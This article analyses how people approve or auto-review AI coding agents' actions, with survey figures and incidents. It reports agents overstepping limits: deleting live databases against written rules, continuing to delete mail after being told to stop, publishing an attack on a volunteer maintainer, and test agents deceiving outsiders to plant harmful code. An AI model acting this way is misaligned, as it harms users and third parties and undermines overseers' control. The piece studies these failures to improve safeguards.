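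OpenAI has published a snapshot of 10,000 actions that its coding agent, Codex, took inside the company. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,280 of these actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. A second model reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

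Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 1%, but these rates don't show which reviewer is stricter because the two check different kinds of actions. Rejection rates also leave out the dangerous actions that a reviewer approves.

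### How approval loses its value

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Approval prompts are useful only if users reject harmful requests much more often than harmless ones.

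In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Suppose people approve dangerous requests at that rate and harmless ones at 97%, and 100 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. They would approve about 86 dangerous requests and 9,603 harmless ones. Dangerous requests would fall only from 1% of all requests to 0.89% of approved ones, yet the records would show that a human approved every action that went ahead.

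Repetition makes this worse. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Some users allow every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had done this.

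Some requests are also hard to judge even when people read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

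Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

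*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true figures are probably worse.

Salerno and colleagues also found that people treat some limits as much firmer than others. Almost all were more comfortable granting read-only access, while 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full control of a computer. Most were reluctant to allow deletion, but only 23.4% ruled it out entirely. An approval screen could therefore make deletions stand out from other commands.

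The simplest remedy is to ask less often, by letting the agent work freely in a sandbox and asking only when it needs to leave. Another is to ask users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Separate research by Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out, so they may look most closely at plans. But many rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, and approving a plan doesn't prevent the agent from taking actions that the plan left out.

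Salerno and colleagues recommend stating more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. A request from a purchasing agent could read "Email 40,000 customers; nobody can recall this" instead of naming the email tool. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They suggest letting users reject a whole approach instead of one action at a time.

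The coding companies mostly favour replacing routine approvals with a model's review. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work.

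Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action. This approach suits reversible actions, but irreversible ones still need a check beforehand.

### What organisations say about their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said AI could now do things on its own that "would have required human approval a year ago". Their companies may still require approval for other actions. A company that had stopped requiring approval for restarting a printer could answer yes, even if a manager still approved every payment.

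Of the same respondents, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent is permitted to do, making it the least popular option. The security company Illumio may have paid for the survey, and its vice-president interprets the results in Zorz's article. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it benefits if companies worry about agents' access.

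Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A survey by Darktrace, another security company, found that 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their security operations, while 70% let it act only with human approval. The two surveys could both be right, because Zorz's figure covers any change over the past year and Darktrace's covers current practice in one department.

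Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), distributed by the security vendor Netskope, surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity professionals and covers more directly which systems agents can change. Agents could make changes in collaboration tools at 53% of organisations, in email at 40%, in code repositories at 25% and in identity systems at 8%. Access to identity systems may matter most, because they control who can log in to everything else. In the same survey, 91% of organisations learned what an agent had done only afterwards.

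Two smaller sets of results suggest that organisations are more confident than they should be. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had taken steps to ensure this. The survey was conducted for Cequence, which sells security products. On reversibility, the Australian news agency AAP carried results from Rubrik, which sells data-recovery products. Only 30% of organisations had fully tested whether they could roll back an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover every agent or type of incident.

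These companies all gain from alarming results, and the people who answer such surveys may not be typical. The gap between two answers from the same respondents, such as 84% and 49%, is therefore more informative than either number alone. None of these results shows how many organisations limit an agent's spending or the number of people it can affect.

### Four incidents by dimension

The table sorts four well-documented incidents by dimension. It has no column for money, because a spending cap wouldn't have prevented the main harm or attempted harm in any of them.

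| Incident | Targets | Reversibility | Affected parties | Limit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | Deletion, later reversed | People and companies in the database | An instruction to change nothing |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | A named volunteer | A public post that readers can't unread | The volunteer | The project's review of proposed code |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database instead of a test copy | Immediate deletion, later reversed | Car-rental firms and their customers | A written rule against destructive commands |
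| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | People and organisations outside the test | Messages that nobody can unsend | Software maintainers and, potentially, users | A sandbox around the institute's other systems |

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how an agent deleted live data belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't realise that it also allowed deletions of live data.

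The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. It also removed the backups that Crane could see, leaving a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the deletion but not about everything else. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, including some limited to one project and environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway had copies of the data stored elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's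 entire database* (2026) confirms that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the deletion. A delay would have made it easy to undo. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's servers, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests too.

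The written rule did not stop the agent. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but this is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whatever the cause. In a similar case, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit then began separating test databases from live ones, which enforces a limit on the agent's targets without relying on it to follow instructions.

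Yan mentions a third example, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames failures like these on database tools rather than agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, but the PocketOS case supports the point, because the same agent with a narrower token couldn't have deleted the live data.

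An agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes to accept, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for "prejudice" (Willison, 2026).

The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, called it a "social experiment" and apologised. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that ran on a schedule with minimal supervision. According to The Decoder, the operator claims not to have requested the post or read it before publication. Nobody can check this claim, but the harm to Shambaugh would be the same whether or not it is true.

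Matplotlib's code review did not protect the reviewer from the post the agent published about them, though it did protect the code. The operator could have let the agent propose code freely while requiring approval before it published anything about a named person. A backup would not have helped because people had already read the post.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusual because it includes the uneventful runs. The institute, part of the British government, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. These included an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

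The sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out of it. But the institute had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and hadn't limited which outsiders they could contact. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this as an agent having more capability than its intended authority. The agents also had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, though the Replit and PocketOS cases suggest that such an instruction might not have been enough.

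A human maintainer rejected the harmful code, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute now plans tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block actions during a test. A list of permitted download sites would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions, unless those sites also let agents post messages or code.

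The ten runs are about 8% of the 122, but this isn't a failure rate for ordinary agents, because the institute had switched off the companies' misuse filters and an error in the instructions sometimes made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs, and it accounted for nine of the ten and for 17 of the actions. Its runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. The institute also doesn't know how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

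### What incident reports can't establish

Most incident reports, like the inquiries into trading losses, leave out similar tasks that ended without trouble. Companies also have little reason to publish mistakes they fixed quietly, so the known cases are neither a full count nor a random sample.

In the study of damaged files, for example, users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports (28%). But a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. If that share were typical of the agents in the reports, automatic approval would be only slightly more common among the failures than in ordinary use. The two figures come from different sets of users, so comparing them can't show whether it is more common.

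Most of these accounts come from people or organisations with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed two suppliers, and Abdelwahab works for one of them. The AI Security Institute investigated its own test, although it plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's examples of actions that its permission checker blocked are useful but also promote the product. In one, Claude had to arrange read-only access to billing data but tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

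Incident databases can repeat errors from early reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry, says all the backups were lost and describes "significant data loss". Railway recovered the data from its other copies, so a count of permanent losses based on that entry would wrongly include this case.

A company can avoid some of these problems in its own records by logging every task, including the uneventful ones. For each action, the company should record the amount committed, the system affected, whether anyone could undo the action, and how many people it reached. It should also log blocked attempts, because a month without damage could mean either that the agent behaved well or that the limits stopped it.
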